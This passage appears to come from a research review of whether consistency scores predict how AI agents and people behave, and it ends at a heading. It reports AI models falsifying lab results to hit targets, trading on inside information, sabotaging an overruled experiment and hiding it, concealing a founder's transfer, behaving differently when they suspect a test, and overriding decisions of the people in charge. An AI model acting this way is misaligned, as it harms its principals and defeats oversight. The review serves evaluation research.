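$$P(\text{harmful action}) = P(\text{reaches a decision}) \times P(\text{chooses harm, given a decision})$$

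Suppose that two models each cause harm in 10% of runs. One always reaches a decision and chooses harm one time in ten. The other reaches a decision in only 20% of runs, but chooses harm in half of them. The second model would become much more dangerous if it got better at finding the relevant emails, even if its preferences stayed the same. A forced choice could reveal this difference between the models, while the overall harm rate would not. So far, the evidence for this comes from one model that is well behind the current frontier.

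## Does consistency in one setting hold in another?

A consistency test helps predict behaviour only if its findings hold in other settings. Jaipersaud and Creager could predict harmful actions from forced choices because each action followed directly from the choice. Real work usually differs more from the test, because someone else writes the instructions, the stakes change, and the agent has a different job. The agent might keep the same preferences across these changes, or it might stay just as consistent while its preferences change. Researchers have looked for both kinds of stability in language models and in people.

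### One decision, worded five ways

The most direct test on models comes from Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They put nine models into three simulated jobs. Each trial gave the model a scripted history and ended with a single decision that reasonable people could make either way:

- Chemical spill: an agent monitoring an industrial site sees a leak developing. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would allow intervention, but its instructions prohibit this without a manager's approval.
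- Upsell: a technical support agent can recommend a dearer plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost.
- Finance: an agent that signs up customers for a financial service can answer a question about data policy directly, or send a link to the privacy policy, as its instructions prefer.

The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, keeping the facts and figures the same. They also raised the stakes in five steps. For example, the leak ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Finally, they either left the dilemma open or settled it by adding a fact that put everyone on the same side, such as a manager's permission to intervene.

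They ran each of the 25 open versions 100 times and each of the 50 settled versions 20 times. That makes 3,500 trials per scenario and 10,500 per model.

### Four measures of a steady policy

Libert and colleagues scored the models by picking one action in each scenario, such as entering the code, and recording how often the model took it. The rate at stakes level $j$, averaged over the five paraphrases, is $\bar{p}_j$. They did not decide which action was right in the open dilemmas.

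Stability measures whether paraphrasing changes the decision:

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{v_j}{0.30}}$$

$v_j$ is the variance between the five paraphrases at level $j$, minus the variance expected by chance. Its largest possible value is 0.30, which a model reaches if it always takes the action under two paraphrases and never under the other three. $S$ is close to 0 if this happens at every level of stakes, and about 0.55 if it happens at only one.

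Monotonicity allows the decision to change as the stakes rise, but only in one direction:

$$M = \frac{N}{T - \varepsilon}$$

$N$ is the difference between the rates at the lowest and highest stakes, $T$ is the total movement from level to level, and $\varepsilon$ is the back-and-forth movement expected by chance. Suppose a model recommends the upgrade in 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and then 30% of runs. The total movement is 100 points and the net change is 60 points, so $M$ is about 0.64 after the correction for chance. A model whose reversals are no larger than expected by chance gets the maximum score.

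Decisiveness is low when a model's choice resembles a coin toss:

$$D = 1 - \frac{4}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\bar{p}_j(1-\bar{p}_j)$$

A model that takes the action half the time at every level scores 0, and one that takes it 90% of the time scores 0.64. This measure overlaps with stability because $\bar{p}_j$ is an average over paraphrases. For example, a model that always takes the action under two paraphrases and never under the other three has a $D$ of 0.04, even though the wording fully determines its choice.

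The fourth measure, Pareto viability, uses the settled versions. If $c$ is the share of runs in which the model picks the option that everyone now supports, then $P = 2c - 1$, so a model that chooses at random scores 0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four:

$$C = \bigl(S \cdot M \cdot D \cdot \max(0, P)\bigr)^{1/4}$$

### High in one job, low in another

| Model | Chemical spill | Finance | Upsell | Average | Largest gap between paraphrases (points) |
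|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
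| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on finance, so either score would have been a poor predictor of the other. Across the nine models, those that scored higher on the chemical spill tended to score lower on finance, with a rank correlation of about −0.6. Nine models are too few to rule out chance, but there is no sign here that models that are consistent in one setting tend to be consistent in others.

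The last column gives the largest difference that paraphrasing made at a single level of stakes. At one level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from almost never taking the action to almost always taking it, or the reverse, when only the wording changed. A large gap at one level of one scenario barely affects the average, so the overall score can hide it. Kimi K2.6 had the best average despite a gap of 88 points.

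The models responded more sensibly to the stakes, with monotonicity below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost next to nothing and in 2% when it cost half the customer's pension. Low decisiveness was a more common weakness. In the finance scenario, six of the nine models scored below 0.20 for decisiveness, which means their answers to the same question were split almost evenly between opposite choices.

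### Steady agents and correctable ones

The two models with the best scores in the finance scenario behaved in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.81, disclosed the information nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6, which scored 0.80, followed its instructions and held back in 85–90% of runs. An operator who wanted the agent to hold back would be much better off with Kimi K2.6, but could not tell that from the scores.

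Claude also stayed firm after the dilemma was settled. In some of these versions, the legal team told Claude that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. Claude still insisted on giving the details itself. Its Pareto viability was 0.43. If it always disclosed when everyone agreed it should, it held back in only about 43% of the cases where everyone wanted it to. Ignoring the people in charge that often lowered its overall score by only 0.19, to about 0.81. That is the fourth root of 0.43, so the other three measures must all have been close to 1.

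GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored low on the other three measures but chose the agreed option in every settled finance case. Its overall score was 0.41, half of Claude's, but it was the safer of the two here if safety is judged by whether a model accepts correction.

The chemical spill scenario is another reason not to treat a high score as a sign of safety. Several smaller models scored near 1 partly because they did what the engineer asked whatever the stakes, although their instructions prohibited it without a manager's approval. They also switched correctly when the people in charge settled the question, so a model with a firm policy can still be open to correction. Testers need to check for both consistency and openness to correction.

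Libert and colleagues acknowledge that holding a firm preference may be the easiest way to score well, and that training for their score could make models rigid. They want developers to use the score as a check rather than a reward signal, which is more cautious than Andrews's proposal to penalise inconsistency during training.

Their evidence is limited to three scripted scenarios with one decision in each, and the model did not produce the history that led up to the decision. They argue that a model that wavers in a controlled setting will not be steady in a less controlled one. That is plausible, but an agent at work can often look things up or ask a question before deciding, which might settle a choice it wavers on in a scripted test.

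### When a company's name decides whether an agent breaks the law

Libert and colleagues also reran other researchers' published scenario in which a trading agent has a chance to commit illegal insider trading. They changed one surface feature at a time, such as the company's name, the names of the agent's tools or the wording of the messages, and also tried combinations of these changes. They ran each version 300 times on each of seven models.

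Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in none of its runs under some company names and in 88.7% in other versions. The gap between the lowest and highest rates was 71.3 points for Mistral Small 3.2, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. Repeating an identical experiment changed the rate by only 3 to 10 points, so chance cannot explain gaps this large. Rewriting the sentences had the strongest effect, and changing the company's name or the layout had a moderate effect.

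The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also mattered. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. A customer could run an agent at a different temperature from the one the developer tested.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not trade illegally in any of 27,000 reworded trials. They may reliably avoid insider trading in general, or they may have learned to recognise this particular scenario, which had been public for some time. If they recognised it, their record is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a new scenario. Libert and colleagues wrote their three dilemmas partly to avoid this problem.

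Results like these make passing a single test weak evidence of safe behaviour. Suppose that one natural wording in five leads an agent to break the law. A tester who tries one wording has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and one who tries five different wordings still has a 33% chance of missing it.

Rewording a prompt may, however, leave an agent's general pattern of behaviour intact. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents that directed themselves in simulated public services such as healthcare and education. Llama 3.1 8B kept producing files without ever deciding it had finished, however the researchers worded its prompt, and Qwen2.5 7B kept rereading files and rarely produced anything. But the rates of particular behaviours changed a great deal with the wording. In the education scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none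 with one rewording and in all of them with another. With only ten runs of each version, the 60% is rough, but chance does not explain a difference between none and all.

### Changes that should make a difference

A change in behaviour between two versions of a scenario is a fault only if the new version gives the agent no relevant new information. Wording can carry information, as Sher and McKenzie argued, and many changes to a scenario also alter the facts. For example, an instruction to consult a human first gives a trading agent a good reason to wait, whereas a company's name gives it no reason to break the law.

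Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, separated such changes more systematically. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which an AI could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features independently and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. Some features were informative, such as a goal in the AI's instructions, a conflict between the AI and the people around it, or an instruction to act independently. Others should not have mattered, such as the calendar date, irrelevant filler or the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

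They estimated the effect of each feature on the odds of misconduct:

$$\frac{P(\text{misconduct})}{1 - P(\text{misconduct})} = e^{\,b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the workplace, and each $c_i$ depends on the setting of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%.

The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict of goals, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. All four changes give the AI relevant information, which makes this result more reassuring than the insider-trading one. But these effects are averages, so if a new date made misconduct more likely in one workplace and less likely in another, the two effects would partly cancel out.

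Järviniemi and colleagues call six of the 12 features strategic, meaning that they affect whether misconduct would serve the AI's goals. Examples are a threat of replacement, human review of the AI's actions, and whether the misconduct would work. An agent that steadily pursued a goal of its own should respond mainly to these. The strategic features explained about as much of the models' behaviour as the other six, and their share was no larger in more capable models. There was some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict of goals, though this varied between models.

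Järviniemi and colleagues also tried their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, which reduced the risk of wrongly inferring self-preservation. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a story about an AI that faces replacement until a model misbehaves, and the misbehaviour stops when they remove the threat. The threat may not have been the cause, because almost any edit might have disrupted such a carefully tuned story.

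Changing the instructions can shift every model's rate of constraint violations while roughly preserving how the models rank. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 tasks in which an honest result would miss a target. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified, and one model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Each task came in two versions, one that demanded the outcome and one that only described it as desirable.

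| Model | Misconduct when the target was desirable | Misconduct when the target was mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

The correlation between the two rates is about 0.9 across all 12 models, so a buyer could use one version to judge which models would behave worse in the other. But the tasks, tools and files were identical in both versions, and changing the agent's role had a larger effect. The rates of misconduct were 66.7% and 4.5% in two tasks that were nearly identical except for the role.

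Feedback from the environment also matters. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put agents through dilemmas over several steps while another model played the environment and responded to each action. Without that feedback, the rate of misconduct reached 98.7%. This suggests that an agent could behave tolerably when people react to its actions but badly when nobody does. The figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers made the dilemmas as sharp as possible.

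### Whether the model takes the scenario to be real

A scenario can reveal that it is a test. An agent that thinks nobody will be hurt, or that an examiner is watching, has a reason to act differently. Newer models are generally better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of closed models, and in each family the newest release did best.

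It is less clear how much this changes what models do. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company whose managers had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In 12 runs, it remarked that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These rates are similar, but 20 runs are too few to detect a moderate difference.

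A model's remarks are also an unreliable sign of whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations. The signal was almost unrelated to whether a model mentioned being tested, with correlations below 0.19. Gemini may therefore have suspected a test in some of the eight runs in which it voiced no suspicion.

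The same model can also behave in opposite ways within one scenario. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assist a fictional founder who was closing his company and wanted to send investors notices with a payout figure that concealed a $35,000 transfer to himself. In one run, the model sent the notices and later relabelled the transfer in the company's records. In another, it refused to send them. In a third, it sent them, then told the lawyer handling the closure what had happened and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Another model played the founder, so the conversations differed, but the moral question was the same each time.

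Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models fail, and they warn that a low failure rate for one model may only mean that they did not find the version that would make it fail. Forced-choice tests have a related weakness, because a choice between a kayak and an asteroid strike is plainly a test and so cannot show how the model chooses when the consequences appear real.

### People are consistent, but not reliably more so than each other

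Economists have measured consistency in people for much longer, and some have used the scores to explain differences in wealth. They usually calculate $e$, the number Andrews uses for his penalty. It is 1 for someone whose purchases contain no contradictions and falls as the contradictions become more costly.

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested whether the same person gets a similar score twice. In their main experiment, 148 people made 40 decisions about dividing money with their best friend, then did so again. They saw the decisions in three formats: a diagram, a slider and a list of options. The researchers measured reliability as

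$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true differences between people}}{\text{total variance of the scores}}$$

Reliability was between 0.43 and 0.52 when people repeated the same format, and about 0.4 between formats. By the usual standard, reliability below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or above is good. After five months, reliability was 0.51. Five published datasets gave similar results, and the research covered more than 1,600 people in all.

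Nitsch and colleagues think the low reliability is better explained by people differing too little than by careless mistakes. Most participants were highly consistent, and letting people revise some of their choices did not improve reliability. If measurement error contributes a variance of 1 and true differences contribute 9, the reliability is 0.9, but if true differences contribute only 1, it falls to 0.5, even though the test is just as precise. The group's average score predicted a person's second score about twice as accurately as that person's own first score did.

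Language models may present the same difficulty. A cycle rate easily separates a capable model from one that answers at random. It is much less useful for comparing frontier models that all have rates below 1%, which are the models a developer would be choosing between.

A consistency score from one setting can also fail to predict consistency in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated two scores for each of 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. One came from 22 decisions about a gamble with real money, and the other from two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.941 and 0.946, but people who scored higher in the experiment did not tend to score higher in the shop.

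| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gambles in the experiment and purchases in the shop | Close to zero |
| Gambles and sharing money, both in an experiment | 0.41 |
| Gambles and choosing food, both in an experiment | 0.31 |
| Sharing money and choosing food, both in an experiment | 0.25 |
| Different kinds of food in the shop | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Different two-year periods in the shop | 0.11 to 0.19 |

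Noise explains some of the missing correlation between shop and experiment scores. The highest correlation to expect between two noisy scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a shopper's scores in two periods have a correlation of only about 0.15, that is the reliability of the shop score. With a reliability of 0.5 for the experiment, the highest expected correlation is about 0.27. A correlation of that size would have been clear among 1,055 people, so noise alone does not explain why Chen and colleagues found none.

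They think consistency may be a set of separate skills. Their further analysis supports this, because cognitive ability and simple rules of thumb influenced consistency in the experiment, while seasons, discounts and time of day influenced it in the shop. At the usual 5% level, a statistical test could distinguish 77% of people from random choosers in the experiment but only 23% in the shop. Some shoppers may also have had good reasons, missing from the data, for choices that seem inconsistent. For example, someone who buys more meat in a month when they have guests can look inconsistent without having made a mistake.

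### Attitudes to risk carry over better

An agent's preferences may be more stable across settings than its consistency. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and 100 people in three tasks: steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. In each task, each model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and then made a decision, which the researchers placed on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest).

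Collecting both answers separates an agent that sees less danger from one that accepts more of it. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve $E(x)$ for the expected decision at each level of perceived danger $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and measured risk attitude as the area under it:

$$A = \int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

An agent that chose 3 whatever the danger would score 3, and a more cautious one would score less.

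Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The probability of this happening by chance with five models is about 1 in 14,400. The researchers left out the sixth model after seeing the results, but the probability is still below 1 in 2,000 after adjusting for that. This is good evidence that something about a model's attitude to risk persists from one kind of work to another, though the models differed much less from each other than the people did. How sharply a model's decisions changed as the danger rose did not carry over in the same way.

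The sixth model, Grok 4, was the boldest of the six with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. It was also the least consistent within a task. Given similar ratings of the danger, it made its most common decision 80% of the time on average, compared with 88% to nearly 100% for the other models. The tasks may also measure slightly different things, since boldness with the drone meant pressing forward instead of correcting for the wind. Still, an operator who chose Grok 4 to invest boldly because of how it flew the drone would have got the most cautious investor of the six.

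## Where does inconsistency cost the agent?

A consistency score can forecast success only in environments where inconsistent choices leave the agent worse off. The money pump shows that an agent with inconsistent preferences could lose money. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that people actually lose money this way.

### A long search for losses

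Arkes and his co-authors searched the research literature for each kind of inconsistency:

| Kind of inconsistency | Articles they found | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preference cycles | 107 | Nobody lost money repeatedly through cyclic choices |
| Choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on the other | 1,036 | Four articles tested for a cost |
| Choices that change with the wording | Several hundred | Only indirect signs, from classroom negotiations that could affect students' grades |
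| Choices that change when someone adds an irrelevant option | 200 | None |

They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of people who were poorer, less healthy or less accurate because of inconsistency. Respondents proposed ten studies, and only one deserved a closer look.

Arkes and colleagues warn that this lack of evidence does not show that inconsistency has no cost. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, which would leave the question open. Or they may have tested for costs, found none and been unable to publish, which would mean that the costs are usually small. Only four of the 1,036 articles on gambles tested for a cost, which suggests that the first explanation accounts for much of the missing evidence.

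### When a trader exploits the inconsistency

Those four articles are about preference reversals, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. A typical pair has nearly equal average payoffs. One gamble gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, and the other gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Many people would rather play the first but ask a higher price to sell the second.

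Suppose that someone with $2 prefers the safer gamble, but values it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader can then make three deals with her:

| Deal | Her money | What she holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $2 | Nothing |
| She buys the riskier gamble for $5 | Owes $3 | Riskier gamble |
| She swaps it for the safer gamble, which she prefers | Owes $3 | Safer gamble |
| She sells the safer gamble for $3 | $0 | Nothing |

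She has lost $2 without playing either gamble. If her prices reflect her preferences, those preferences form a cycle, with money as one of the options. She prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, values the riskier one at $5, prefers $5 to $3, and values the safer gamble at $3. The experiments therefore come close to a real money pump, although Arkes and colleagues count them separately from the 107 articles on cycles.

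When experimenters traded against people in this way, most of them soon stopped reversing. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth. Chu and Chu (1990) counted 55 reversals in one group before trading began and one after three transactions. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that all but two of 54 participants had stopped reversing after three rounds. But in an earlier experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), people reversed as often as before, although the average loss per reversal fell by 39%.

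Inconsistency costs people money when a trader exploits it, but usually not for long. A consistency score measured before trading might predict losses in the first few rounds, but would be little help in predicting losses in the tenth.

Ordinary market experience is less effective at reducing preference reversals. Reversals became much rarer over five rounds of one type of auction, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money. In another experiment, market experience removed the usual reversal and made the opposite one more common.

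People can also become more consistent through practice alone. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people the same 15 sets of lotteries five times without feedback. By the end, 57.5% chose as if they had a single strict ranking, nearly twice the share at the beginning. Practice may therefore explain part of the improvement in the trading experiments, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 55 reversals to one on its own.

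A language model may not learn from such losses in the same way. It can respond to a loss recorded earlier in the conversation, but the next conversation starts afresh unless someone has saved a note or retrained the model. A trader could therefore repeat the same trick on thousands of copies. But a developer who found the weakness could try to remove it from every copy at once.

### Consistent people are richer

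The best evidence outside the laboratory that inconsistency might be costly comes from household wealth. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment that scored how closely people's decisions matched the maximisation of some utility function. Among similar households, a score one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average) was associated with 15–19% more wealth.

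In a 2011 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues compared people while holding current income, education and family structure constant. Also controlling for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results made little difference.

Even so, the correlation does not show that inconsistent choices made anyone poorer. Wealth might make people more consistent, for instance by giving them practice with financial decisions. Both might also depend on cognitive ability, which Dohmen and Gerasimou found to be higher among people who chose consistently. Controlling for education and income only partly accounts for cognitive ability, because people with the same degree and salary can still differ widely in it.

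Choi and colleagues think the score measures a general ability to make good decisions, which affects real-world outcomes. If so, the households with low scores may have lost money through many kinds of poor decisions, without anyone exploiting a contradiction in their preferences.

A developer choosing between two AI agents might not care which explanation is right, since the score would be useful either way. But it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to train an agent to be consistent, because if the score only reflects ability, raising it through training might not improve anything else.

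Because people's scores are noisy, the true link with wealth could be stronger than the measured one. But a person's score in an experiment was a poor predictor of their consistency in the supermarket, so it is unclear what ability the score measures.

### Inconsistent people who did as well or better

Arkes and colleagues knew of only one experiment that looked for benefits of inconsistency. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems and measured in three ways whether their preferences stayed the same over time. People who broke the rules of time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than those who followed them. The difference remained after controlling for attitude to risk, household income and success in school.

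This can happen because someone can consistently make the choice that pays less. Suppose that people choose between $10 today and $12 in a week, and then between the same amounts a month later. Someone who takes the early payment both times gets $20 and is consistent. Someone who takes the early payment the first time and waits the second time gets $22. Someone who waits both times gets $24 and is also consistent. If most of the consistent people are impatient, the inconsistent people will earn more on average. This may not be what happened in the experiment, but it shows why earnings need not rise with consistency.

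Coherent beliefs can also do harm. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, holds coherent beliefs. They cite an estimate that about 330,000 people died because a similar belief in the South African government delayed treatment.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for a link between consistent and accurate beliefs among 133 people at a large economics conference, 92% of them economists. They asked about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Probability theory requires that

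$$\frac{P(\text{cancer given a positive test})}{P(\text{positive test given cancer})} = \frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{positive test})}$$

For example, if 2.5% of men have the cancer and 5% test positive, half as many men have the cancer as test positive. Someone who thinks the test detects 80% of cancers should then think that 40% of men who test positive have cancer. Berg and colleagues told people what share of men have the cancer and what share test positive. They then asked how likely the test is to detect a cancer and how likely a man who tests positive is to have cancer, and measured how far the answers departed from Bayes' rule.

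The researchers measured accuracy separately, by comparing people's estimates of the risks with published figures. On average, respondents put the lifetime risk of getting prostate cancer at 27% and of dying from it at 6%, while the published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Consistent respondents were no more accurate than the others, and if anything slightly less. The survey had a 96.7% chance of detecting a correlation of one third, so a strong link is unlikely, but it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

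Inconsistent beliefs also did not seem to affect whether the men took the test. The advice of doctors and relatives mattered more than the men's own estimates of the risk. An inconsistent belief can do little harm when the agent does not rely on it, as is often the case for an AI agent that follows a supervisor's instructions.

### A cycle that helps an animal survive

In some environments, the best course of action looks like a preference cycle. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) worked out how an animal should look for food in winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period, and dies if it has none left. There are three places to feed:

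| Place | Chance of finding two units in a period | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When the animal has between 15 and 38 units, it does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This makes sense if the two places in each pair are the only ones it can use for the rest of the winter.

C is better than B because it is no more dangerous and has more food. The choices between A and B and between A and C depend on how quickly the animal can recover from bad luck. In A, it neither gains nor loses energy on average. In B, it gains only a tenth of a unit per period, so it has to build up large reserves before resting in A. In C, it gains half a unit per period, so it can stay safely in A until its reserves are low and then recover quickly.

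A short calculation shows how much the difference matters. If there were no limit on storage, an animal that stayed in a place where it finds food with probability $p$, starting with $n$ units, would eventually starve with probability

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{n}$$

With 15 units, this is about 5% in B and about one in 14 million in C. An animal that always ranked the three places the same way would needlessly risk starvation or predators.

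Arkes and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell whether behaviour is rational from transitivity alone. Defenders of the axiom can reply that the description of each option leaves out the animal's state. Adding its reserves does not remove the cycle, which appears even if the animal has 20 units in all three choices. The description must also include what the animal can fall back on. "A, with C available later" is a different option from "A, with B available later", and treating them as different removes the cycle. The animal is maximising its chance of survival throughout, much as the museum robot was keeping down the longest time that any hall went unchecked.

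A trader also couldn't exploit the cycle. An animal that could visit all three places would never choose B, since C is just as safe and has more food. It would move between A and C according to its reserves.

The reply saves transitivity but makes testing harder, because a tester has to know an agent's state and the options it expects to have later before calling it inconsistent. An AI agent with a limited budget might sensibly use a free but unreliable data source when it can buy better data later, and avoid the same source when it cannot. If the tester does not record which situation the agent was in, the agent's choices could look like a cycle.

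### Good rules of thumb that produce cycles

An agent with limited time or noisy information may also do better with a rule that sometimes produces cycles. Tversky's employer ignored small differences in IQ because the scores were imprecise. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, gives a similar example about buying a car. A buyer who cares most about price could simply choose the cheapest car, which never produces a cycle but means accepting a much less safe car to save $1. A better rule is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and then choose the safer car. Applied to three cars, it gives:

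| Pair | Price difference | Safety ratings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($19,000) or B ($18,600) | $400, ignored | 4 stars or 2.5 | A |
| B ($18,600) or C ($17,800) | $800, ignored | 2.5 stars or 1 | B |
| C ($17,800) or A ($19,000) | $1,200 | Not considered | C |

Only the better rule produces a cycle. Thorstad thinks this is common, for two reasons. Having several strategies helps an agent with different kinds of problem, but it may apply different strategies to similar problems. More complex reasoning often leads to better decisions, but also creates new ways to be inconsistent.

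The buyer could avoid the cycle and still take safety into account by putting a price on each star. At $500 a star, A would be the best of the three cars, followed by C and then B. This takes more thought, because the buyer has to decide what a star is worth. An AI agent can do the arithmetic instantly, but working out how much safety its user would give up for $500 may be no easier for the agent than for the buyer. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest for hurried decisions with several aims that are hard to compare.

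Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues more generally that the axioms can tell people how to choose only in "small worlds", such as lotteries, where they know every possible outcome. In other situations, he considers a rule of thumb rational to the extent that it suits the environment, which he calls ecological rationality.

One of his reasons is that nobody can check a large set of preferences for consistency. Comparing every pair of the ten websites that existed in 1992 would have taken 45 comparisons, but by 2016 there were over a billion websites, and it would have taken roughly $6 \times 10^{17}$. Checking every pair is therefore impractical, but an agent can be consistent without doing it. If the agent gives each website a score and always picks the one with the higher score, its preferences will never form a cycle, and it needs only one score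 per website. The harder problem is finding a score that reflects everything the agent should care about.

### AI traders in simulated markets

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a market where mistakes cost them simulated money. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 also equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so an agent that understood the market would value a share at 14 throughout.

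Henning and colleagues first ran markets with 20 copies of the same model, then mixed markets with four copies of each of six models:

| Model | Average squared gap between price and 14, single-model markets | Average final portfolio, mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 680 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 671 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 688 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 690 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 669 |
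| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 674 |

All six models kept prices much closer to 14 than people did in the same experiment, where the gap was about 430. But the two models that priced shares most accurately did not earn the most. Trading only moves money and shares between agents, so an agent that never traded would have ended with about the average, 679. GPT-4o ended with less than that, despite pricing shares almost perfectly when it traded with copies of itself.

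One possible reason is that the best strategy depends on the other traders. In one of the three mixed markets, prices rose well above 14 before falling back, so an agent that sold its shares as soon as the price passed 14 would have missed the higher prices. Earnings also differed by only about 3% between the best and worst models, and three markets are too few to rank the models reliably.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used a similar market with 14 more models and saw more mistakes. The agents expected recent price movements to continue, and they tended to sell shares that had risen since purchase and keep those that had fallen. Prices sometimes rose far above the shares' true value, and some agents wrote that they intended to profit from the bubble while it lasted.

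Holding on to shares that have fallen is a kind of inconsistency, because what a share will earn does not depend on what its owner paid. If an agent paid 18 for a share and refuses to sell it for 16 in the last period, it will receive an average dividend of 0.7 and then 14 for the share, or 14.7 in all. Selling would have given it 16.8 after interest. An agent that had paid 12 for the same share might have sold it.

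Ouyang and Sui also found that prompts discouraging particular biases made the bubbles smaller, while prompts encouraging those biases made the bubbles larger. An agent's mistakes in a market therefore depend partly on its instructions, so a consistency score measured under different instructions might not predict them.

Neither experiment tested whether the models' preferences formed cycles, so they do not show whether models with fewer cycles earn more.

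### Attempts to exploit a model directly

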